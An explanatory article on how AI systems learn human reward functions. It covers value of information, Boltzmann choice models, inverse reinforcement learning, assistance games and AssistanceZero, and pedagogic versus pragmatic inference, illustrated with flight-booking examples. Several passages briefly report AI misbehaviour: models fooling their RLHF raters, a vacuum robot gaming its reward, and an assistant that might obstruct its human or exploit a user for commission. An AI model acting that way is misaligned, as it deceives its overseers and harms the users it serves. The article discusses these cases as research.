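# Communicating reward models between humans and AI agents

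## Why the AI has to be told what the human values

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs information about what that person wants, which it usually lacks at first. The person can provide it by giving an order, stating a rule, correcting a mistake, choosing between two options, or acting normally while the system observes. Companies that build language models gather this information in bulk by asking people which of two answers is better, then training the model to produce the kind they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Research on these exchanges draws on decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions earn a numerical reward.

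One small example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A traveller asks an assistant program to book a flight to London. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this request as an example because it doesn't specify the traveller's budget, preferred hour or tolerance for layovers. In a simpler version, there are two flights, a cheap one in the evening and an expensive one at seven in the morning, and the only unknown is whether the traveller cares about saving money or arriving early.

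A *reward function* gives each action a number for how good it is for the person. Here it gives 1 to the right booking and 0 to the wrong one. Which booking is right depends on the *reward parameter* θ, which in this case is either "cheap" or "early". R(a;θ) is the reward of action a for a traveller whose parameter is θ. The traveller knows θ, but the assistant has only a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible value of θ. The assistant's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it knows, for instance "book whichever flight has the higher expected reward under the current belief".

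Real preferences have more parts than this, but the same structure. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) introduced a flight-booking game in which every flight had eight features, including carrier and price, and θ was a list of eight weights, one per feature. The reward of a flight was the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Each weight could take five values from −1 to 1, so there were 390,625 possible sets of preferences.

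### What it is worth to be told

How much does the assistant's ignorance cost the traveller? Compare two situations. In one, the assistant learns θ first and then books; in the other it has to book on its belief alone. The difference in expected reward is the value of being told:

E_θ[max_a R(a;θ)] − max_a E_θ[R(a;θ)]

E_θ is the average over the belief about θ, and max_a is the best that any available action can achieve. The two terms apply these operations in a different order. In the first, the assistant picks the best action for each θ before averaging. In the second, it has to pick a single action for all values of θ.

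An assistant that knows θ always books the right flight, so the first term is 1. If "cheap" and "early" are equally likely, an assistant that does not know θ is right half the time whichever flight it picks, so the second term is 0.5 and being told θ is worth 0.5. Being told is worth less when the prior (the assistant's belief before any message arrives) is more certain. If the assistant already gives "cheap" a 90 per cent probability, it books the evening flight and is right 90 per cent of the time, so being told adds only 0.1. At 99 per cent, being told adds 0.01.

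Communication can still matter when the prior is sharp, because its value also depends on the payoffs. Suppose that a traveller who needs to arrive early has a job interview, so booking this traveller on the evening flight scores −10 instead of 0. If the assistant still believes "cheap" with 90 per cent probability, the evening flight has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, while the morning flight has 0.1. The assistant should therefore book the morning flight, even though it is probably the wrong one. Being told what the traveller values is now worth 0.9, nine times as much as before, although the belief is the same. A program that communicates only when its confidence drops below a fixed threshold would treat the two cases alike, which is one of the faults Dong and colleagues find with such thresholds.

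Ronald Howard described this way of pricing information in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory", which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. In his example, a company bids for a contract while unsure of its own costs and the lowest rival bid. Its best bid earns an expected profit of 27/96 (in whatever unit the contract is priced). Learning its costs exactly before bidding would add 1/96 to that. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, although the range of uncertainty about the bid was only twice as wide. The rival bid is far more useful to know because it determines whether a given bid wins. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

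For the traveller, too, a preference is worth communicating only if it would change the assistant's action. A strong preference for window seats is worth nothing to an assistant that cannot choose seats. No interview or questionnaire about θ can be worth more than having a clairvoyant reveal θ outright.

### How a choice becomes evidence

People seldom state θ outright, so the AI usually has to infer it from their actions. It does this with *Bayes' rule*, updating its belief in each value of θ by multiplying the old belief by the probability that a person with that θ would have acted as this person did, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

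The rule needs a model of how people choose. A model on which they always choose the best option breaks at the first slip, because it gives a mistake probability zero. The usual remedy is *Boltzmann choice*, which makes better options more likely without making them certain. In the version of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, adapted here to the notation above, the probability that a person picks option c is

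P(c | θ) = exp(β·R(c;θ)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′;θ))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person had. The number β is the *rationality constant*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfection, as *Human irrationality* (2021) explains.

Suppose β = 1, the odds are even, and the assistant sees the traveller pick the cheap evening flight for an earlier trip. A traveller who cares about money makes that choice with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and one who cares about time makes it with probability 0.27. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's belief in "cheap" rises from 0.50 to 0.73. A second such choice raises it to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. With the original payoffs, the value of being told θ falls from 0.50 to 0.27, then to 0.12 and 0.05. Behaviour can therefore substitute for explicit statements to some extent, but a single noisy choice is a weak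 substitute because it raises the assistant's chance of booking correctly by only 0.23, less than half of what a plain statement would achieve.

The formula covers much more than shopping. Jeon and colleagues apply it to a person who switches a robot off in a panic. The person could have let the robot carry on, so pressing the button is evidence that whatever the robot was about to do had a very low reward. But the AI often has to guess what the options were. If the morning flight had sold out before the traveller looked, booking the evening one reveals nothing about θ, and an assistant that assumes both were available will learn something false.

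The assistant also has to guess β, and guessing too high does more harm than guessing too low. Our traveller with β = 1 picks the flight they value less 27 per cent of the time. After such a choice, an assistant that assumes β = 1 gives the wrong θ a probability of 73 per cent, which a few later choices can correct, while one that assumes β = 3 gives it 95 per cent. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that, with simulated feedback, overestimating people's rationality damaged the inferred reward much more than underestimating it did. This is because, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

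No value of β in the Boltzmann model helps if people err systematically. For example, a traveller who always clicks the top search result is choosing neither randomly nor rationally, and the AI will mistake the order of the results for a preference. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes more generally that if Boltzmann choice cannot explain people's behaviour even when their reward is known, an AI cannot recover the right reward from their behaviour alone.

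### Writing the reward down once

It seems the person or the engineer could avoid all this inference by writing the reward function down at the start and letting the machine maximise it.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also warned that a machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points at the cost of national survival if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Where people cannot easily step in once a machine is running, he wanted them to check beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016)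 opens with that line and adds two cases. In one, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold and gets exactly what he asked for. In the other, taken from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

Each of these machines does what it was told to do. The traveller who writes "lowest fare" and gets a thirty-hour journey with three changes has the same problem on a small scale. The rule worked for the flights the traveller had in mind when writing it, but not for this one. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) distinguishes such failures from ordinary technical ones. Better computer vision should reduce crashes by self-driving cars. But a recommendation system that promotes addictive or polarising material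 because it was told to maximise engagement is already doing its job well, and a more capable optimiser would be better at exploiting the gap between the stated goal and the intended one.

Written rewards are still useful under this argument, but the AI shouldn't treat them as final. Jeon and colleagues treat a stated reward as one more human choice, which the AI should weigh alongside everything else the person does as evidence about the intended reward. "Lowest fare" is then strong evidence that the traveller wants a cheap ticket, but it doesn't rule out that they also mind spending thirty hours in transit.

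### Watching without asking

The alternative to communication is to infer what a person values from their behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes behaviour, assumes that it is optimal or nearly so, and works out which reward function it would be optimal for. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave algorithms for this problem and identified its main weakness, which is that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that gives every action the same reward fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Similarly, if the cheapest flight on a route is always also the earliest, even a hundred bookings won't reveal whether a traveller prefers cheap flights or early ones. Lin and colleagues describe a traveller who takes an expensive JetBlue flight. From the booking alone,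 a program might well infer that the traveller prefers expensive flights, when the traveller actually likes JetBlue and would have been glad to pay less.

More data of the right kind can narrow down the candidate reward functions. A second weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task as though nobody were watching. In their example, a robot is learning to make coffee. Someone who makes a cup efficiently and in silence never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has been left on the heating plate. A person who wants the robot to learn will stop to explain, and will open the cupboard to show it the spare coffee even when they don't need any. A program that assumes efficient behaviour can only interpret opening the cupboard as part of making coffee or as something the person values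 in itself. The robot also cannot ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead propose a cooperative game, now called an assistance game, in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is.

A kitchen robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. It should use what it learns about θ to update its belief, while its objective remains to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A program that copied the inferred reward function as its own would end up competing with people for the coffee.

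### Does a language model already know?

Much of this may seem dated to a reader in 2026. The robot in the kitchen starts with no knowledge of people, whereas a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of writing by and about them, including what they like, regret and complain about. Perhaps it already knows what humans value and doesn't need to be told.

Nobody has to tell a language model that travellers dislike landing in the wrong city. Its prior over preferences that nearly everyone shares is so sharp that telling it about them adds almost nothing. This is a real difference from the robots of 2016.

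Even a model that knows exactly how travellers differ will sometimes book the wrong flight. If 60 per cent of those who make this request want the cheap flight and 40 per cent want the early one, the model books the cheap flight and is wrong four times in ten, so being told is still worth 0.4. The model knows how preferences are distributed among travellers, but not what this traveller prefers. Dong and colleagues state that greater capability cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity without outside input. Losses also grow with the number of preferences left unstated. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) describes a language model that guesses any of a user's preferences it has not asked about, where each wrong guess reduces utility by one unit. If there are ten independent preferences and 70 per cent of people share the common answer on each, the best possible guesser still gets three wrong on average.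 A record of the user's past bookings would help, but that record is itself a message from the user.

The other reply is that a system can know what a user values without using that knowledge for the user's benefit. A booking assistant trained to maximise commission could hold an accurate belief about the traveller and use it to pick the most expensive ticket the traveller will tolerate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could leave this possibility aside because their robot is built to maximise the human's reward. They held that misalignment in AI, unlike that between employer and employee, comes entirely from the machine's missing information, since anyone who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. A language model's policy is instead shaped by training, so whether the model uses its knowledge of a user for the user's benefit depends on what the training rewarded.

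## The cooperative game in which actions carry reward information

An assistance game gives the human and the AI a single reward function, which only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the game from these parts, with a robot in the role of the AI:

- S, the states the world can be in, for instance whether the coffee pot is full.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot. The two sets can differ.
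- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ after the two players act.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward for a given state and pair of actions if the parameter is θ.
- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

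At the start, only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose an action, receive the same reward and see each other's action. The robot's policy can depend on every state and action so far, but not on θ or the rewards, since the robot could infer θ from the rewards. The best pair of policies has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, but theirs treats the human as part of the environment. In the cooperative game, the human is a player, so she can choose her actions for their effect on the robot's belief.

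### Why teaching pays

The definition doesn't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both can increase the reward they share. Showing the robot the spare coffee takes her a few seconds now, but the total reward goes up if it saves the robot a long search tomorrow. For the same reason, the robot benefits from watching her, asking her questions, or making a bad first cup while she is there to correct it.

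The shared reward also removes a reason for the AI to deceive the human. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that in RLHF a model can earn reward by fooling the people who rate its answers. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ and not on anyone's opinion of the AI, so the AI gains nothing by fooling the human. This holds in a simulation, where the programmer picks θ and can compute the real reward. With a live user, nobody can compute it, so any training signal has to come from an estimate.

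### Reducing two players to one belief

Games in which the players hold private information are usually very hard to solve. Each player has to reason about what the other has seen and what the other thinks it has seen, and in the worst case the computation grows doubly exponentially. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a planning problem for a single agent, a coordinator who sees everything except the human's reward parameter θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "if you want coffee, go to the machine; if you want tea, fill the kettle". The human applies the rule to her own θ and acts, and the coordinator updates its belief about θ from her action. Every pair of policies in the game corresponds to a coordinator plan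 that earns the same reward. The coordinator's problem has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameter.

It follows that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot bases its actions only on the current state and its current belief about θ. The human bases their actions on the state, θ and the robot's belief.

With four actions per player and three possible values of θ, the coordinator chooses among 4³ = 64 rules for the human and four actions for the robot, or 256 options at each step. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell eliminates most of these options. Because the human knows everything, a program can work out her best reply to each of the robot's plans and ignore every other rule. In a small cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the time to find the robot's best policy from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes,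 the older method ran out of memory.

The second result concerns a robot that acts alone after a period of learning. It gets no more evidence about θ, so its belief stays fixed. A policy's expected return is then the average of its returns under each possible θ, weighted by that belief. Because returns are sums of rewards, this average equals the policy's return under the mean reward function, so the robot should maximise the mean reward under its belief. The booking assistant did this when it weighed a 10 per cent chance of a missed interview at −10 and chose the flight that was probably wrong. A human teaching the robot therefore only has to move this mean far enough to change what the robot does, and doesn't have to convey θ exactly.

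### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-move game to illustrate the incentive to teach. The human goes first and can make two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot then acts alone and can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1, and the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

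If the human acts as though there were no robot, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, two paperclips 2θ, and one of each θ + (1 − θ) = 1. She therefore makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. All three options tie at θ = 0.5, the only value at which she makes one of each.

A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for making 50 of each item, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for 90 of either item.

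Now suppose that the human knows how the robot will respond. Her choice is really between three totals: 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. She is indifferent between the first two when

92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

Setting 92θ = 51 gives the other boundary, θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between the two she makes one of each.

At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she loses 0.02 by making the mixed pair. But the robot then makes its mixed batch, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, a gain of 4.1.

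The robot's best replies stay the same under this new behaviour. If the human makes two staples, the robot now infers that θ is below 41/92, and making 90 staples is still its best response. If the human makes one of each, the mean of θ is still 0.5. Each policy is therefore the best reply to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. In this equilibrium the human does not demonstrate the task as well as possible, although the robot replies exactly as it would to a human who did.

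Averaged over all values of θ, the two players together earn 69.00 if the human acts as if alone and 69.27 in equilibrium. The gain is small because even a robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28. With three possible signals, the human conveys nearly all the information about θ that would help the players earn more.

### Instructive demonstrations

The example proves that expert behaviour can be a suboptimal way to teach, but not that the difference is ever large. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether it was large by simulating a robot moving around a grid. The reward at each point was a weighted sum of features, each centred on a known location, with weights between −1 and 1 that the robot didn't know. In the first half of each run, a simulated human steered the robot. In the second half, the robot started from a random position and acted alone, using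 the reward function it had inferred by inverse reinforcement learning.

The simulated human followed one of two policies. The expert went straight to the point of highest reward and stayed there, which taught the robot where that point was and little else. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the path's reward. φ_θ is the average total the robot would expect from someone whose parameter is θ. The second term penalises paths whose feature totals differ from φ_θ, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to be informative. In a grid with two areas of high reward, this demonstrator visited both.

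Each policy was run on the same 500 random reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features. The main measure was regret, the reward lost because the robot acted on its inferred reward function instead of the true one. The other two measures were the KL divergence, a measure of how differently the two reward functions predict that people would move, and the plain distance between the two sets of rewards. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages, where lower is better:

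| | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With 3 features, instructive demonstrations nearly eliminated the regret. With 10 features, they cut regret by almost three quarters, even though the inferred rewards remained nearly as far from the true ones (13.3 against 15.3). A robot can evidently act well even with a poor overall estimate of θ.

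A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be, using a parameter λ that works like β in Boltzmann choice. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot with λ = 0 expects the human to move randomly whatever θ is, so it learns nothing from the path. With a very high λ, it expects the human to take the single best path for each θ. Many values of θ share the same best path, so the robot can't distinguish between them by watching the human. A robot that allows for some noise expects the human to sometimes visit even the second-best area, so it can learn from a detour there.

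No people took part in these experiments, and the human's policy was computed with full knowledge of the robot's algorithm. Real teachers will be less precise, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to drift towards this kind of teaching. If they do, software that assumes expert demonstrations will be wrong about its most experienced users.

### Learning while helping

Both examples separate learning the reward from acting on it. So does RLHF, which fits a reward model first and then trains the policy on it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah, Freire and colleagues argued for combining the two. The main advantage, which *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) takes from their paper, is that an assistant that learns as it acts can reduce the uncertainty that matters for its decisions.

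In the flight-booking game with eight unknown weights, a program that has to learn the reward function before acting needs a good estimate of all eight, because it doesn't know which flights it will face. An assistant already choosing between two flights that differ only in price and carrier needs only the weights for price and carrier. It can also start with actions that are useful under every θ it considers possible, as when a kitchen robot boils water before it knows whether the human wants coffee or tea.

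Laidlaw and colleagues credit the same 2020 paper with simplifying the problem by fixing the human's policy, so that finding the AI's best response becomes a planning problem for one agent. This is much easier than solving for both players, but it treats the human as part of the environment, as Fern and colleagues did. A human with a fixed policy doesn't adapt her teaching to the AI, so the model of her must include any teaching from the start.

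### Scaling up to a building game

For years researchers solved only small assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, where the goal is a house blueprint and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. The human sees the blueprint and the assistant does not. Both can move around an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, placing and breaking blocks. A correct placement or removal earns +1 and an incorrect one earns −1. The game has no chat, so the assistant learns about the blueprint only by watching the human build. It needs to know very little about the blueprint for some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, but a lot for the final decorations.

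They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. The assistant built none of the house. Most of its blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of many variants built 7 per cent of the house, but it was rewarded only for the blocks it placed itself. They note that with this reward the problem is no longer an assistance game, and that the assistant could be dangerous because it may gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

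Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. Simulating a move requires knowing what happens after it and how good the result is. Here, what happens depends on the human's next action and how good it is depends on the hidden blueprint, so a neural network predicts both the action and the blueprint. The network gives a probability for each type of block at every location in the grid, and the search averages the reward over these predictions. The predictions are the belief in the 2016 theorems and the average is the mean reward, but the belief comes from a trained network instead of Bayes' rule.

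The AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house when paired with a simulated human. The human's building actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80 per cent of the blueprint, compared with 71 per cent for the human alone.

The quality of the assistant depended heavily on how the human was simulated. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models using 18 recorded house-building games by five people. Models that choose actions purely to earn reward, including one that approximates Boltzmann choice, predicted real players badly, built much faster than they did and produced the worst assistants. Imitating the recordings gave far better predictions, but the simulated player built slowly. The model they chose combines imitation with planning. It predicted people well and worked at about their speed. Boltzmann choice may still be good enough for inferring a preference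 between two flights.

With this better model, they compared three ways of training an assistant. An autocomplete-style assistant, trained to predict the human's next action without seeing the blueprint, built 2 per cent of the house. The same network, trained further to imitate an expert human helper, built 3 per cent, and the assistant trained in the game built 26 per cent. The human needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the assistant trained to imitate an expert, and 179 with the assistant trained in the game.

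Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in random order: alone, with the imitator, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human helper. They rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked the way it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block off the top, it would infer the intended height from that one action and remove the rest of the row.

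This is good evidence that an AI can solve a large assistance game well enough to help real people, but weaker evidence against RLHF, which the study did not test. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a single step in this game, often just a move to the left, is too hard for a rater to judge. The imitator represented only the first stage of RLHF, in which a model learns to copy answers written by people. It learned the helper's role from about nine games, so its poor performance is not very surprising.

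### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how a language model might be trained this way. The user's and assistant's messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task, which the user sees but the assistant doesn't. A second language model would play the user, and a third would read the description and judge whether the conversation had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation rather than on how good its next reply looks. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden even from the user, so that the assistant would be rewarded for finding bugs the user would never notice.

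They proposed this as future work and ran no experiment on it. The problem of modelling the human would remain and become harder, because a language model playing a user would have to be vague, forgetful and inconsistent in the ways that users are. The judge would also be a problem, because it has only a written description of the task, which can leave out what matters, just as "lowest fare" did.

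Some later work avoids inferring θ. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that an assistant in this kind of game needs a model of the human's reward function, and that even a small error in that model can lead the assistant to do serious harm. It proposes training the assistant to increase the human's *empowerment*, roughly her ability to affect what happens next, whatever her goals are. The online survey *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists a paper by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, that applies the idea to language models. The approach is limited in the booking example because keeping both flights available preserves the traveller's options, but the assistant eventually has to buy a ticket and needs to know which one.

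### The agreement behind the solution

The optimal pair of policies is the best the two players could do if they agreed on a joint strategy before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agreement is unrealistic, since a company that programs a robot can't also choose the customer's policy.

In the paperclip game, the players could also settle on the opposite code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". A human who values only staples would then make two worthless paperclips and receive 90 staples. If she made two staples instead, she would get 90 paperclips, so she has no reason to depart from the code on her own. The robot has no reason to either, so this code is also an equilibrium. It earns 68.3 on average, only about 1 less than the natural one. But if she uses the reversed code and the robot uses the natural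 one, she makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more, and all 92 are worthless to her.

In this game it is easy to guess which code people would use, but in others it is not. Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that trains on terrain without lava and will later have to decide whether to cross some. If the human has two equally good routes through the training ground, she can use one to mean "lava is fine" and the other to mean "avoid lava". Either assignment of meanings is optimal, so the robot has to guess which one she is using, and if it guesses wrong it will do the opposite of what she wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who meet over many rounds and so have a chance to learn from one another.

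AssistanceZero avoids the need for this agreement by modelling how people play and training the assistant to respond to that. Its success with sixteen strangers suggests that the model was accurate enough for building houses. But a wrong model can make the results much worse. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the human is still learning which options she likes, whereas the cooperative game assumes she knows θ from the start. An assistant that took this into account improved her results, but one that treated her early experiments as the choices of someone who already knew her preferences could leave her worse off than having no assistant.

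## When the human teaches and the AI reads actions as signals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues programmed a simulated teacher to take detours that showed a robot more of her reward function. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people teach this way without being told how.

### How people demonstrate

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who didn't know where the goal was, did after watching their moves. When the goal was up and to the right, going up first was the clearer route, because someone going right first could also have been heading for another goal in the lower right corner. Over three trials per goal, people with a partner watching took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, compared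 with 1.05 for the others.

In the second experiment, players crossed a grid to reach a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles were safe, and each of three other colours could be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2), which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own moves. The experimenters also told half of them that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their bonus.

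The people who were teaching walked over a wider mix of safe colours. They also went back to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Stepping on and off an orange tile doesn't help someone reach the goal, but it is good evidence that orange is safe. The teachers still earned about as many points as the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that nobody is teaching, recovered the reward function more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the others'.

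In a follow-up in *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed the 464 recorded paths to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Watching a teacher's path multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Telling viewers that the person was trying to teach them multiplied the odds by 1.14. Most of the benefit therefore came from the better demonstration rather than from knowing that the person was teaching.

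### Reading an action for its purpose

A *literal AI* interprets each action as if the human were only trying to do the task. A *pragmatic AI* assumes that the human may have chosen the action to teach the AI something, so it also considers what she could have done instead.

People make pragmatic inferences about one another from very little information. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026), 60 participants placed keys on trays to help someone else work out which door each key opened. Another 50 participants then looked at the most common placements and guessed the doors. In one layout, the key lay on a central tray, equally far from both doors, so distance alone favoured neither. The guessers favoured door 2, because a helpful person with the key to door 1 would have used one of the trays on the left.

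The pragmatic model predicted where people put the keys far better than a model that only minimised walking distance (a correlation of 0.95 against 0.32). It predicted the guesses only slightly better (0.95 against 0.91). All the participants were human, and the helper had the hidden information, whereas in an assistance game the person being helped has it.

### Solving the game with a human who teaches

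Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of reasoning to the assistance game in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. By their account, it was the first formal analysis of value alignment to use psychologists' tested models of how people think.

The human makes a Boltzmann choice, valuing each action by the total reward she and the robot can expect after it. This value includes the effect of her action on the robot's belief, so she teaches only when teaching raises that expected total. The robot knows that she chooses this way and uses the same choice rule to update its belief about θ.

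The value of the human's action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on the action's value, so the problem is circular. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step of the task, at each step looking for values and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

In their kitchen example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the human waits instead of adding spinach. Given these same actions, a literal robot fails to work out that she wants soup, while a pragmatic robot works it out and helps her finish it. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad, and knew the robot was watching, would have added the spinach.

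With four possible recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which one she wants, they computed how often the pair would cook the right meal:

| Human's rationality β | Literal robot, human ignores its inferences | Pragmatic robot, human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human is so erratic that neither pair does much better than guessing. From β = 2.5 upwards, the gap between the pairs is large, but they differ in both the human and the robot, so we can't tell from the table how a pragmatic robot would do with a human who is not teaching.

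In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games with a faster method and found the same teaching and pragmatic interpretation in the solutions. Teaching and pragmatic interpretation are not guaranteed to remove all ambiguity. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that the method of Fisac and colleagues may not let the human distinguish every hypothesis from the others.

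### Four levels of reasoning

The method is also slow, because a program has to find consistent values and interpretations for every belief the robot might hold. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) replaces the circular reasoning with four levels, each responding to the one before. The human acts first in each turn, and the AI sees her action before replying.

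- **H0, the human who acts as if alone.** She works out what each action would be worth if she had to do the whole task herself, then makes a Boltzmann choice.
- **R1, the literal AI.** It assumes that the human is H0 and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It then makes a Boltzmann choice among its replies, based on their expected reward under that belief.
- **H2, the pedagogic human.** For each of her possible actions, she predicts what R1 would believe and how it would reply. She values the action by the reward the two of them would then earn, and makes a Boltzmann choice.
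- **R3, the pragmatic AI.** It assumes that the human is H2, updates its belief accordingly and gives the reply with the highest expected reward.

Only R3 actually replies to anyone. The other three are models that it uses to interpret what the human does.

### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate the difference between R1 and R3 with a building task. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the AI will each add one more. The human wants either a tall shape, which needs one block on top and one at the side, or a wide shape, which needs both at the side. Each added block scores 1 if it is correct and -1 if it is wrong.

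Suppose she wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. R1 reasons that H0 would certainly do this if she wanted the wide shape, but might also do it if she wanted the tall one, which also needs a block at the side. The action therefore makes the wide shape more likely, but not certain.

In general, let b be the AI's prior belief in the true goal and b′ its belief in a rival goal. As H0 becomes perfectly rational, she chooses evenly among her optimal actions. If the true goal has k optimal actions, she takes any one of them with probability 1/k. If the rival has m, she takes any one of those with probability 1/m. After an action that is optimal for both goals, Bayes' rule gives R1 a belief in the true goal of

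(b/k) / (b/k + b′/m) = m·b / (m·b + k·b′)

This is less than 1 whenever the rival's prior probability is above zero. It is an upper limit if every optimal action for the true goal is also optimal for the rival, because no optimal action by the human can then rule the rival out.

For the wide shape, k = 1 and m = 2. With only two goals, b′ = 1 − b, so the ceiling is

2b / (1 + b)

If the AI starts with b = 0.25, its belief in the wide shape rises to at most 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, even if it assumes the human is perfectly rational.

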